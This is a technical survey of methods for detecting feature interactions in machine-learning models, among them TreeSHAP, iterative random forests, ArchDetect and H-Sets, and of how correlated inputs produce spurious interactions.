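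Lou and colleagues designed FAST to build models as well as to inspect data. They add the top pairs to the additive model as two-dimensional terms, each of which an analyst can plot as a heat map. Explainable boosting machines, a widely used type of interpretable model, follow this design. In the original experiments, adding pairs reduced the additive model's error by an average of 16% on five regression datasets and 19% on five classification datasets. Random forests, which can represent interactions of any order, had average errors 17% and 21% lower than the additive model's.

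Such gains are weak evidence that the selected pairs are the right ones. On a telecommunications dataset, 1,000 pairs chosen by FAST roughly halved the additive model's error, but 1,000 random pairs gave 93% of that improvement. The dataset has fewer than 1,200 feature pairs, so almost any choice of 1,000 would include most of the useful ones.

### TreeSHAP interaction values

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for tree ensembles. Its interaction values divide each prediction further, into one part for every feature and one for every pair of features. The calculation uses the expected prediction when only some of the features are known. To calculate this for a tree, the algorithm follows the splits on known features as usual. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training rows.

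With two features, the pair's value is

(both known) − (only x₁ known) − (only x₂ known) + (neither known).

This is the four-cell contrast with "unknown" as the second value of each feature. When a model has more than two features, TreeSHAP repeats the calculation for every possible set of other features that could be known, then averages the results, giving each set size the same total weight. Software usually lists the pair twice, once in each order, with half the value in each entry.

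In the row where both features are 1, the three-leaf tree with a = 3 and b = 2 predicts 5 with both features known, 3 with only x₁ known, 1 with only x₂ known and 0 with neither known. The pair's value is 5 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 1. In the other three rows it is −1, −1 and 1.

These local values average to zero, so a global ranking must use the mean of their absolute values over the rows. The pair then scores 1, which correctly describes the tree even though the target function is additive.

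Taking absolute values row by row also reveals interactions that don't show up in an averaged surface. Suppose a tree ensemble has learned x₁x₂x₃, where the features are balanced and independent. In a row where all three features are 1, the calculation for x₁ and x₂ gives 0 if x₃ is unknown and 1 if it is known, so the pair's value is the average, ½. In every other row the value is ½ or −½, so its absolute value is always ½. All three pairs therefore score ½, even though their partial dependence surfaces are flat.

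However, the function ½(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃), which has no three-way interaction, gives the three pairs the same scores. The single-feature parts are also hard to interpret. In the row of ones, the three pairs contribute a total of 1.5, but the prediction is only 1, so TreeSHAP assigns −1/6 to each feature, although none has a main effect. A 2024 extension, TreeSHAP-IQ, computes separate values for larger sets of features. It ranked pairs no better in Gao and Sun's tests, where both versions placed 87% of the true pairs in the top 15.

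### Iterative random forests

Additive Groves and FAST have to build large interactions from pairs. In *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017) return to decision paths to search directly for large sets of interacting features. Their method, iRF, has three stages.

In its first stage, the method trains a random forest and measures each feature's Gini importance, which is how much splits on that feature improve the separation of the classes. It then trains a new forest in which important features are more likely to be available at each split, and repeats this several times. Because each split has a limited choice of mostly relevant features, trees tend to use the same ones along their paths. A feature that has little effect by itself gets more chances to appear below a split on the feature it interacts with, where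 it becomes useful.

The second stage looks for sets of features that many paths share. The algorithm picks a random data row of the class of interest and lists the features on its path in a random tree. It keeps only those that also appear on a second random path, then on a third, and so on. A set that lies on 90% of the paths has a 59% chance of surviving five of them, compared with 0.2% for a set that lies on 30%. The amount of computation hardly depends on the size of the set.

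Finally, iRF repeats the search on bootstrap samples of the data. A set's stability score is the share of samples in which it turns up.

Basu and colleagues applied this method to 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit flies, about a tenth of which are active enhancers (stretches of DNA that switch on genes) in the early embryo. The features measured how strongly various proteins bind to each sequence and how the cell has chemically modified the surrounding proteins. Nine sets of three features had a stability score above 0.5 after five iterations, compared with none after one iteration, which is an ordinary random forest. The predictions were equally accurate after one and five iterations, so comparing accuracy could not establish whether the nine sets were real.

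One of the sets consisted of the proteins Zelda, Giant and Krüppel. On test data, fewer than 10% of the sequences with little Krüppel were active, whatever the levels of the other two. With more Krüppel, up to 60% were active when Zelda and Giant were both abundant. This is good evidence for a three-way interaction.

Basu and colleagues could compare their results for pairs with earlier research. Of the 20 protein pairs with a stability score above 0.5, 16 had been reported before. The criterion was fairly broad, since a pair passed if one protein regulated the other. The result is hard to judge without knowing how many pairs outside these 20 would also have passed.

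The simulations used outcomes generated from AND, OR and exclusive-or rules on four of 50 features, with 20% of the labels flipped. An ordinary forest never recovered the complete set of four. Given enough data, iRF always ranked that set as the most stable of its size after four or five iterations. The extra iterations also produced more false sets, but most of these had low stability scores.

These tests show that iRF can find the features in a rule, but not that it can distinguish a rule from a sum. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not separate additive from non-additive forms, and suggest following up its results with tests of non-additivity. Two features with strong main effects will appear together on most paths of a deep tree in every bootstrap sample, and so receive a high stability score without interacting. This may be why iRF placed only 44% of the true pairs in the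 top 15 in Gao and Sun's comparison.

Gini importance, which iRF uses for its weights, has a related weakness. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, simulated gene interactions to test separately whether a method can find a feature that acts through an interaction and whether it can recognise the interaction as such. Gini importance usually found the feature, but main effects of other features masked the interacting ones. In iRF, strong main effects can therefore take up much of the weight that a weaker interacting feature needs.

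### Signed features and a recovery guarantee

Behr, Wang and colleagues (2021) show in *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests* what path counts can establish under ideal conditions. They record the direction of each split as well as the feature, so "x₁ low" and "x₁ high" are different signed features. The depth-weighted prevalence of a set of signed features is the probability of collecting the whole set on a walk down a random tree, with a fair coin toss deciding the direction at each split. For a set of s signed features, this prevalence is at most (1/2)ˢ, because the coin must land the right way s times.

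The following example compares an AND rule, where the outcome is 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both low, with an additive function, where each low value adds 1. Half the trees split first on x₁ and half on x₂, and each tree stops splitting when further splits would gain nothing.

| Signed features | Highest possible | AND rule | Additive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ low | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| x₁ low, x₂ low | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
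| x₁ low, x₂ high | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| x₁ high, x₂ high | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The prevalence of "both low" is the same for both functions, so it cannot reveal the interaction. A simple count of shared paths would be higher for the additive function, which has no interaction, because a random walk meets both features every time under that function and only half the time under the AND rule. The two functions differ in the prevalence of single features. For the additive function, "x₁ low" reaches the limit by itself. Under the AND rule it falls short, because trees that start with x₂ never split on x₁ when x₂ is high. The interactions are thus the sets that reach the limit and have no smaller subset that does.

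Behr and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, this approach recovers all the interactions in a sum of such threshold rules, along with the direction of each feature. The result requires each split to choose from a random selection of features whose size is a constant share of the total. If every tree in the example started with x₁, "x₁ low" would reach the limit under the AND rule too. If each split had only one random feature to choose from, the paths would carry no information about the outcome.

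The proof also assumes that the features are independent and that no feature belongs to two interactions. Without the second condition, the correct signed sets can be ambiguous. For example, a function that is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both low or both high, and 0 otherwise, can also be written as 1 minus two rules, one for "x₁ low, x₂ high" and one for "x₁ high, x₂ low". The pair interacts in both descriptions, but the signed sets differ. Simulations by Behr and colleagues suggest that weak correlation between features does little harm. For genetic data, where neighbouring positions on a chromosome are often strongly correlated, they propose keeping only features that lie far apart.

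## Detecting interactions in a single prediction

ArchDetect looks for interactions in a single prediction. Unlike TreeSHAP, it works on any model, because it uses only the model's outputs. Tsang and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as half of a system called Archipelago, whose other half computes attributions.

### The two-context score

ArchDetect applies the four-cell contrast to an input and a baseline, so each feature takes only two values. For max(0, x₁ + x₂) with input (1, 1) and baseline (−1, −1), the contrast is 2, as in the first section. ArchDetect divides the contrast by the product of the two features' distances from baseline to input and squares the result, which gives (2 / (2 × 2))² = 0.25. For text and images, Tsang and colleagues set both distances to 1.

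With more than two features, the number of contexts grows quickly. Each remaining feature can take its input value or its baseline value, so a pair among 40 features has 2³⁸ contexts, about 275 billion. Averaging the squared contrast over all of them is impossible in practice. ArchDetect uses only two contexts, one with all the remaining features at their input values and one with all of them at their baseline values:

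score = ½ × [(contrast in the input context)² + (contrast in the baseline context)²].

Squaring keeps opposite signs from cancelling. For x₁x₂x₃ with an input of ones and a baseline of minus ones, the contrast for x₁ and x₂, divided by the distances, is 1 in the input context and −1 in the baseline context. These average to zero, like the function's flat partial dependence surface, but their squares average to 1.

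The number of predictions ArchDetect needs grows with the square of the number of features. For the input context, it needs the model's output for the original input, for each version with one feature replaced by its baseline value, and for each version with two replaced. For the baseline context, it needs the output for the baseline and for each version with one or two features replaced by their input values. Because feature pairs share most of these predictions, the total for p features is p² + p + 2, or 1,642 for 40 features.

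### Merging pairs into sets

To find larger interactions, ArchDetect keeps the highest-scoring pairs and merges any that share a feature. Tsang and colleagues kept the top three pairs for sentences and the top five for images. Because of the subset property, if ArchDetect finds all the pairs inside a larger interaction, the merged set contains the whole interaction.

Features in the same merged set do not necessarily interact with each other. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the features x₁ and x₃ do not interact in any context, but merging puts them in one set because both interact with x₂. A long chain of such products would produce one large set in which most pairs do not interact. For one film review, Archipelago displayed the set "regret, not extreme enough". Linking four words takes at least three pairs, and only the three highest-scoring pairs were available for merging, so the other three pairs in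 the set had scored lower. The set could reflect a single four-way interaction or three overlapping pairs.

Tsang and colleagues merge overlapping pairs because their attribution score, ArchAttribute, requires sets that do not overlap. ArchAttribute measures how far the prediction moves from its baseline value when only the chosen features take their input values. For example, the function x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ rises from 0 at a baseline of zeros to 3 at an input of ones. The sets {1, 2} and {2, 3} would each score 2, for a total of 4, because the main effect of x₂ is counted twice. The merged set scores 3, the correct total. For the phrases that each method scored most extremely, ArchAttribute had a correlation of 0.84 with human sentiment labels, compared with 0.29 for the Shapley Taylor interaction index, which uses non-additivity as the attribution. This is good evidence for the attribution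 score, but it does not test whether ArchDetect selects the right pairs.

### Interactions that both contexts miss

Using two contexts is safe if we assume that no interaction among more than three features depends on a mixture of input and baseline values. Tsang and colleagues argue that a blank token is meaningless and so should not form special combinations with particular words. Three-way interactions don't require this assumption, because when ArchDetect tests a pair of the features, only one other feature is involved, and the two contexts cover both of its values.

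With four features the assumption can fail, because a blank also means that a word is absent, and its absence can affect the prediction. Suppose the function is x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄), where 1 stands for a feature's input value and 0 for its baseline value. The product is zero in the input context, where x₄ = 1, and in the baseline context, where x₃ = 0. ArchDetect therefore gives x₁ and x₂ a score of zero, although their contrast is 1 when x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0. A sentence might behave like this if x₄ were a word such as "hardly" that cancels what three other words express together.

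*The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) rewrites ArchDetect in a form that explains the failure. Multiplying out the function gives x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃x₄. In the baseline context, the contrast for x₁ and x₂ is the coefficient of x₁x₂ alone, which is 0. In the input context, it is the sum of the coefficients of all products that contain both features, which is 1 − 1 = 0. Squaring the contrasts doesn't help because the terms in the input context cancel before the squaring.

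Merging sometimes repairs the damage. In this function, x₄ has a contrast of −1 with each of the other three features in the input context. ArchDetect detects those three pairs and merges them into the correct set of four. Other mixtures defeat the merging step as well:

| Function | Pairs with a nonzero score | Sets after merging |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄) | {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
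| x₁x₂(1 − x₃)(1 − x₄) | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
| x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄)(1 − x₅)(1 − x₆) | none | none |

The last function contains a six-way interaction, yet all 15 of its pairs score zero. The interactions ArchDetect misses here contribute nothing to the difference between the predictions at the input and the baseline, because each of these functions is zero at both. They matter more to someone who wants to know how the prediction would change if some of the words were removed.

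### The synthetic and redundancy tests

Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on four functions with 40 features, using an input of ones and a baseline of minus ones. One function was a sum of products and main effects. The other three contained conjunctions, terms that equal 1 when every feature in a list has a specified value and −1 otherwise. ArchDetect reached an AUC of 1.0 on all four. The other methods also did well on the sum of products, with Neural Interaction Detection lowest at 0.94. On the functions with conjunctions, two-way ANOVA, Neural Interaction Detection and two Shapley-based indices scored between 0.48 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

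These functions suit ArchDetect by design, as Tsang and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the conjunctions list 20 features, all at input values or all at baseline values. A pair from such a list has a nonzero contrast only if the other 18 features have the right values, which happens in one of 262,144 combinations. A method that samples contexts at random will almost never test that combination, whereas ArchDetect always does. The only conjunction with mixed values has three features, the most that the assumption allows. ArchDetect would also have missed a conjunction of ten input values and ten baseline values.

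The two-context score can be a poor estimate of the average over all contexts. For a pair that belongs to one 20-feature conjunction, the score is 131,072 times that average. It is better understood as a measure of interaction at the input and the baseline.

Tsang and colleagues tested whether more contexts would change the results on real models by adding contexts one at a time and checking how many of the top pairs stayed the same. They used BERT, a language model, on film reviews and ResNet152, an image classifier, on 100 photographs. Adding the baseline context to the input context changed the top pairs a lot. Adding a third context, a random mixture of input and baseline values, changed them much less, and they soon stabilized.

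The large change at the second step is a good reason to include the baseline context. The stability afterwards is weaker evidence for leaving out the mixtures. Each new context has a smaller weight in the average than the one before, so the list tends to settle regardless of the model. A few random mixtures are also unlikely to include the particular one in which an interaction appears. The test therefore suggests that interactions confined to mixtures do not dominate the top of the list, but some could still exist.

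### Choosing a baseline

A different baseline can add or remove interactions. Tsang and colleagues replace words with underscores and parts of a photograph with black. A region that is already black cannot interact with anything, because replacing it leaves every prediction unchanged. This may have affected their analysis of COVID-Net, a chest X-ray classifier, where the detected sets tended to lie on the great vessels near the heart. Lungs look dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline changes them less than it changes the bright centre of the chest.

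Tabular data rarely have a neutral value, since no age or income means "no signal". Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, takes replacement values from other data rows instead. The method keeps the remaining features at their input values, computes the contrast against each of 200 sampled rows, and averages the results. For the term 5x₃x₄ with independent features, this average is

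5 × (x₃ − mean of x₃) × (x₄ − mean of x₄).

If x₃ and x₄ are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, an input with both at 0.9 has a score of 0.8, and an input with x₃ at 0.9 and x₄ at 0.1 has a score of −0.8. When x₃ is 0.5, the score is zero for any value of x₄. The model multiplies the two features in the same way for every input, so these scores differ only because of how far each input lies from the average row.

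### Words, patches and pixels

The analyst also has to decide what counts as a feature. If each pixel is a feature, a 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 features, and testing every pair with ArchDetect would take about 2.5 billion predictions. Tsang and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey that interaction detectors for images therefore use superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels. With 50 superpixels, ArchDetect needs 2,552 predictions.

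Grouping pixels hides every interaction inside a patch. If x₁ and x₂ belong to the same superpixel, they always change together, and x₁x₂ becomes part of that superpixel's main effect. A patch that covers both a dog's ear and some of the background can interact with other parts of both the dog and the background. Merging would then join all of these parts.

Text raises the opposite problem, because language models often split words into smaller tokens. One review in the Archipelago paper calls a film "lousy", "unwatchable" and "unlistenable", and ArchDetect detected an interaction between the pieces of "lousy" and a distant "un". In another review, it picked out "-oherent", the end of "incoherent". An interaction between two pieces of the same word may reflect only how the tokenizer splits that word.

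Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, return to individual pixels by using second derivatives instead of the four-cell contrast. Their method builds a set of interacting pixels as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions with a segmentation model, and start from the pixel in a region that a single-feature attribution method rates most important.
2. Compute the second derivative of the class's logit with respect to that pixel and every other pixel, and add the pixels for which it exceeds a threshold.
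3. Repeat from the newly added pixels until the set reaches a size limit (2,000 for the ImageNet photographs) or no more pixels qualify.
4. Build further sets from other regions, usually five in total.

This avoids computing all 1.26 billion pairs, but it changes what the method detects. In networks built from max(0, z), second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so Mehrotra and colleagues replace that function with a smooth approximation. The results therefore describe interactions close to the input in a slightly different network. The derivative itself, not its absolute value, must exceed the threshold, so two pixels that weaken each other's effect cannot qualify as a pair. The third step can also join pixels that do not interact directly, as merging does in ArchDetect.

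Mehrotra and colleagues did not test H-Sets on models with known interactions. They scored its maps of important pixels on 1,000 correctly classified images by removing the most important pixels first, filling the gaps with estimates from the surrounding pixels, and measuring how far the classifier's output fell. A higher score means a larger fall. DeepLift, which appears in the ImageNet results below, is an older method that rates each pixel separately:

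| Network | Archipelago | DeepLift | H-Sets | H-Sets with random starting pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| ResNet101 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

H-Sets beat Archipelago on all four networks, and again on a dataset of bird photographs. But DeepLift, which ignores interactions, did better than H-Sets on two of the networks. H-Sets was also slower than Archipelago, taking 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 8 to 14.

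The choice of starting pixel, which does not involve interactions, made a clear difference on every network. The interaction threshold hardly mattered. The MobileNet score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.8. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that the score barely depends on which pixels count as interacting. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the detected interactions are real.

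### Redundancy and synergy

ArchDetect's square removes the sign of an interaction, so a user cannot tell whether two features strengthen or weaken each other. Even the signed value can be ambiguous. Oh gives an example with two models, in which each feature is high in half of the data rows and the calculation averages over the rows wherever a feature is unknown:

| Model and input | Both known | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | Neither known | Interaction |
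|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂, both high | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| x₁ AND x₂, only x₁ high | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the OR model, either feature is enough, so each makes the other unnecessary. In the AND model, the low value of x₂ prevents x₁ from having an effect. Oh distinguishes the two situations by also measuring the effect of the other features without x₁. On trained models, this identified 74% of the cases where another feature made x₁ unnecessary and 76% of those where another feature prevented x₁ from having an effect. Labels based only on the effect of x₁ and its interaction value were wrong in all of these cases.

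*A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (Shamail and McWhite, 2025) places redundancy and synergy on a single scale. The method describes a whole dataset rather than one prediction. It gives a model the features one at a time in random order and records how much each addition reduces the mean squared error. For features A and B, each trial becomes a point, with A's reduction on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The points form two clouds, one for trials in which A came first and one for trials in which B did.

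If A and B carry the same information, whichever comes first gets the credit. The A-first cloud then stretches along the horizontal axis and the B-first cloud along the vertical one. If the features help only in combination, the credit goes to whichever comes second, and the clouds swap directions. The L-score measures this pattern:

L = n₁ × n₂ × (h₁ − h₂) / 2.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the shares of each cloud's variance along its main direction, so a narrow cloud has a value close to 1. h₁ and h₂ range from 1 for a horizontal cloud to −1 for a vertical one. The subscript 1 refers to the A-first cloud. L is therefore close to 1 for redundant features, close to −1 for synergistic ones, and near 0 when the order makes no difference.

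On simulated data, Shamail and McWhite found a strongly negative score when the outcome was x₁³x₂ plus noise, and a strongly positive one when the outcome was x₁ and x₂ was a noisy copy of x₁³. SHAP interaction values detected only the first relationship, while correlation and mutual information detected only the second. When the outcome was x₁x₂x₃, each pair of features scored about −0.7, and the error fell substantially only when the third feature was added, regardless of the order.

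A positive L-score is not evidence of an interaction. When the outcome is just x₁, a model can predict it without any joint effect, however closely x₂ copies x₁. In Oh's OR example, by contrast, the two features can be independent in the data, and the model makes them interchangeable. Real features can be correlated and also interact, which would push the L-score in opposite directions and could leave it misleadingly close to zero. The method also needs many trials, since even ten features can be ordered in 3.6 million ways.

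### From single predictions to the whole model

A single nonzero contrast proves that two features interact in the fitted model, but it does not show how much the interaction matters for other inputs. Tsang and colleagues found that the user's device and the banner's position interacted in one prediction by an advertising model, and concluded that the model uses the device to target the position. They would need results from many predictions to support such a general conclusion.

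Averaging local scores can produce a good global ranking. Oh tested this on random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks trained on each of seven simple functions of eight features. For a function with k true pairs, Oh checked the k pairs that the method ranked highest. In single predictions, between 86% and 91% of these were true. After averaging the absolute scores over 20 inputs, the true pairs came first for every function and every type of model. Averaging helps because a real interaction recurs across inputs, while many errors do not. The task was fairly easy, however. On the harder functions in Gao and Sun's comparison, Archipelago placed 77% of the true pairs in the top 15, compared with 88% for interaction energy.

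As with TreeSHAP, the scores need to be converted to absolute or squared values before averaging. Even then, an average can hide a rare but strong interaction. A pair that scores 10 in 1% of rows and zero elsewhere averages 0.1, less than a pair that scores 0.2 everywhere. Recording each pair's highest scores alongside its average would show the difference.

Pooling also requires that a feature mean the same thing in every input. The columns of a table meet this condition, but the third word of a review or the fifth superpixel of a photograph does not. With text, an analyst can instead pool by word, for instance by averaging the score for "not" and "good" over all reviews that contain both.

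## False interactions from correlated inputs

Correlation between input features can make all of these detectors report interactions that the target function lacks. During training, a model may learn to use one feature in place of another. After training, a detector may evaluate the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. When features are correlated, there are also several reasonable ways to divide a function into main effects and interactions, and these can give very different interaction strengths for the same pair of features. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

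### Substitution inside the model

Suppose the target function is x₁², which has no interaction, and the data also include x₂ = x₁ + d, a near-copy of x₁. Here x₁ is standard normal and d is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then x₁x₂ = x₁² + x₁d. The mean squared difference between x₁x₂ and x₁² on the data is only 0.01, while x₁² has a variance of 2. A model that has learned x₁x₂ therefore predicts almost as well as one that has learned x₁², but it contains a strong interaction, with a four-cell contrast of 4 when both features move between −1 and 1.

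More data helps as long as x₂ is not an exact copy of x₁. If the outcome also contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, the product x₁x₂ fits a sample of 100 rows better than the square x₁² about 31% of the time. With 1,000 rows this falls to about 6%, and with 10,000 rows it almost never happens. But a flexible model can also learn a mixture of the two, such as 0.7x₁² + 0.3x₁x₂, which has a contrast of 1.2 and still fits better than the square in about 7% of samples of 10,000 rows.

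Decision trees make such substitutions easily. Let the target function be x₁, with values between 0 and 1, and let x₂ be an almost exact copy. A tree splits first at x₁ = 0.5. It then needs to divide the lower half at 0.25 and the upper half at 0.75, and for this a split on x₂ works as well as a split on x₁. If chance favours x₂ both times, the tree gives nearly every row in the data the same prediction as a tree that uses only x₁. Its predictions for other inputs reveal an interaction:

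| | x₂ = 0.1 | x₂ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| x₁ = 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Raising x₂ adds 0.25 in the first row and nothing in the second. More generally, Friedman and Popescu explain that a model can approximate a curved main effect either with the feature alone or with interactions that involve features correlated with it, which makes low-order and high-order interactions hard to distinguish within a group of highly correlated features.

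Substitution can occur even when the correlation coefficient is zero. If x₁ is symmetric around zero and x₂ = x₁², their Pearson correlation is zero, but x₁x₂ equals x₁³, so a model can represent a cubic main effect of x₁ as an interaction. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) recommends checking features with at least one measure of nonlinear dependence as well as the Pearson coefficient.

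Substitution also creates proxy pairs. If the target function contains x₁x₂ and x₃ is a near-copy of x₁, a model can represent part of the interaction as x₃x₂. Gao and Sun found that XGBoost did this in nearly every run when the correlation was 0.9, but that a neural network rarely did.

A true interaction can disappear in the same way. The product of any two features satisfies

x₁x₂ = ½x₁² + ½x₂² − ½(x₁ − x₂)².

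For the near-copy above, the last term is only −½d², which averages −0.005. Two main effects therefore reproduce a true interaction between x₁ and x₂ almost perfectly, so a model without the interaction would predict about as well.

An interaction that comes from substitution exists in the fitted model but not in the target function. It has little effect on predictions where data exist. In the near-copy example, moving each feature by 0.1 gives x₁x₂ a contrast of only 0.01. The contrast of 4 depends on inputs such as (1, −1), where the gap between the features is 20 times its standard deviation.

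### Extrapolation by the detector

Partial dependence and ICE curves change one feature without adjusting the others, so they often use inputs like (1, −1), which are rare when the features are strongly positively correlated. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model with pregnancy status and gender as inputs, where these methods would test pregnant men as often as pregnant women. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, a detector may combine a value of 1.5 for one with −1.5 for the other, a difference of 3, even though the standard deviation of that difference in the data is only about 0.45. A grid that spaces its values by quantiles and weights them equally gives this combination as much weight as any other.

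Training hardly constrains a model's predictions in regions without data. Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with an outcome equal to x₁ plus a little noise, and a second feature, x₂, that had no effect on the outcome. They drew 200 rows with a correlation of 0.9 between the features, trained a random forest, and repeated this 100 times. Where data existed, the forests' average prediction was roughly x₁. Elsewhere, it also depended on x₂. For example, the corner with high x₁ and low x₂ was empty, so a leaf covering it takes its value from rows elsewhere. In some trees, those rows have high values of both features, and in others they have low values of both. The forest averages the predictions of these trees.

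Across 100 neural networks trained on such data, the predictions varied much more away from the data than within it. A network's error away from the data therefore changes more from one training run to the next than a forest's error, which is largely a bias that recurs in each new forest.

In a larger simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus noise, so no features interacted. Hooker and Mentch trained models on 2,000 rows and measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much the error grew. When all the features were independent, every model's ranking matched the true coefficients. When only x₁ and x₂ were correlated, at 0.9, the flexible models (random forests and neural networks) ranked them above three features with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear regression still ranked all the features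 correctly, because a straight line extrapolates correctly when the target is linear.

More data reduced the error but didn't remove it. In a variant with smaller coefficients for x₁ and x₂, their average rank should have been 4, counting from the least important feature. Under strong correlation, that average stayed at 5 or higher, even with 5,000 rows.

These experiments measured feature importance, but interaction detectors use the same predictions. In the two-feature simulation, ICE curves followed the true relation reasonably well where there was data but could be far from it elsewhere. Curves that depart from it in different places are no longer parallel, and non-parallel curves are the usual sign of an interaction.

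Inglis and colleagues tested the H-statistic on Friedman's ten-feature function, where x₄ and x₅ have separate linear effects. They replaced x₅ with 0.3x₅ + 0.7x₄, which raised its correlation with x₄ to about 0.92, and trained a random forest on 1,000 rows. The unnormalised H then showed a moderate interaction between the two features. They attribute this to bias in the partial dependence curves. Substitution could also have contributed, because the trees could split on both features along one path. They used a single simulated dataset and reported the result only as a colour on a heatmap, so the test shows that the error occurs but not how often or how strongly.

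In a model of college enrolment, Inglis and colleagues found high H values among the numbers of applications, acceptances and full-time undergraduates. They judged these interactions probably spurious because the three inputs are highly correlated and have similar rising effects. Their plots hide the parts of each surface outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every point. This keeps readers from interpreting extrapolated areas but doesn't change H. The hull can also include areas without data, such as the hole in the middle when the points form a ring.

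Lampa, Lind and colleagues tested H on more realistic inputs in *The identification of complex interactions in epidemiology and toxicology* (2014). They simulated 27 environmental contaminants in the blood of 1,000 people, using the distributions in a Swedish health study and allowing some industrial chemicals (PCBs) to correlate. The outcome depended on a four-way interaction that included one of the PCBs, an interaction between another contaminant and sex, and a curved main effect. With boosted trees, H identified the true interactions in every scenario except the noisiest, along with some spurious ones. The scenarios differed only in the amount of noise, so we can't tell from them how many of the spurious interactions came from correlation.

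Even a highly accurate model can produce misleading partial dependence curves when its inputs are correlated. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, trained neural networks on 100,000 simulated rows in which some features had correlations of about 0.985. In one simulation, the network explained 98.8% of the variation in validation data, compared with 98.9% for a perfect model, yet two of its partial dependence curves that should have been flat clearly weren't. In another simulation, with an additive target and equally strong correlation, partial dependence closely matched ALE. The risk from extrapolation therefore depends on the function and the fitted model.

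An interaction found by extrapolation exists in the model, but possibly only at inputs where there is no data. In that case it is not evidence about the target function, which may not even be defined at those inputs. For example, a car that cannot exist has no true expected number of claims. If the inputs are rare but possible, the model's behaviour there may still matter. Molnar and colleagues note that extrapolation can be the right choice for studying how sensitive a model is outside its training distribution.

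### Dividing a function when features are correlated

Even when the function is known exactly, its interaction can be strong or weak depending on which inputs count. Partial dependence weights combinations as if the features were independent. Hooker and Mentch describe an alternative that Hooker published in 2007, which weights them by how often they occur. For two features, write

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂).

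The constant f₀ and the main effects f₁ and f₂ are chosen to minimise the average of

[f(x₁, x₂) − f₀ − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)]²

over the distribution of the data, and f₁₂ is whatever remains. The interaction is thus the part of the function that the best additive approximation can't reproduce on realistic inputs. With more features, the decomposition continues with terms for every pair, every triple and so on. With independent features, it gives the same main effects and pair terms as partial dependence.

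With correlated features, the results can differ greatly. Take f = x₁x₂ for standard normal features with correlation ρ. Liu and colleagues derive the main effects under partial dependence and ALE, and solving the minimisation gives those for Hooker's method. Leaving out constants, the main effect of x₁ is:

| Method | General formula | At ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 |
| ALE | ρx₁²/2 | 0.45x₁² |
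| Hooker's decomposition | ρx₁²/(1 + ρ²) | 0.50x₁² |

Under partial dependence, the whole product of the two features counts as interaction, with a mean square of 1 on independent inputs. Under Hooker's decomposition, the interaction's mean square over the data is (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²), which falls from 1 when the correlation ρ is 0 to 0.45 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.02 at ρ = 0.9. When the features are strongly correlated, their product follows their squares closely, so the main effects account for almost all of it.

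Any such division changes only the interaction's measured strength, not whether it exists. If the target function is x₁x₂, the interaction is still real. Partial dependence is useful for finding out what the function does when the features vary separately, and Hooker's version for finding out how much an additive model would lose on data like those already collected.

Hooker's method is harder to use with many features because it needs an estimate of their joint distribution, which is unlikely to be accurate in high dimensions. To isolate x₁, it also has to estimate a function of all the other features at the same time. Hooker and Mentch suggest fitting an additive model to the black-box model's predictions instead, which avoids extrapolation and needs no density estimate.

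### What the remedies fix

Most remedies address either what the model learns or where the detector looks, and few remove proxy pairs:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Effect on proxy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive for repeated splits | Substitution | None |
| Separate main-effect terms | Substitution | None |
| ALE | Extrapolation | Keeps those present where data exist |
| Conditional sampling | Extrapolation | Keeps those present where data exist |
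| Grouping correlated features | All three, within the group | Merges them with the true pair |
| Removing near-copies | Substitution and extrapolation | Leaves one pair, possibly the wrong one |
| Refitting on new data | Extrapolation errors that vary between fits | Keeps those that both models learn |

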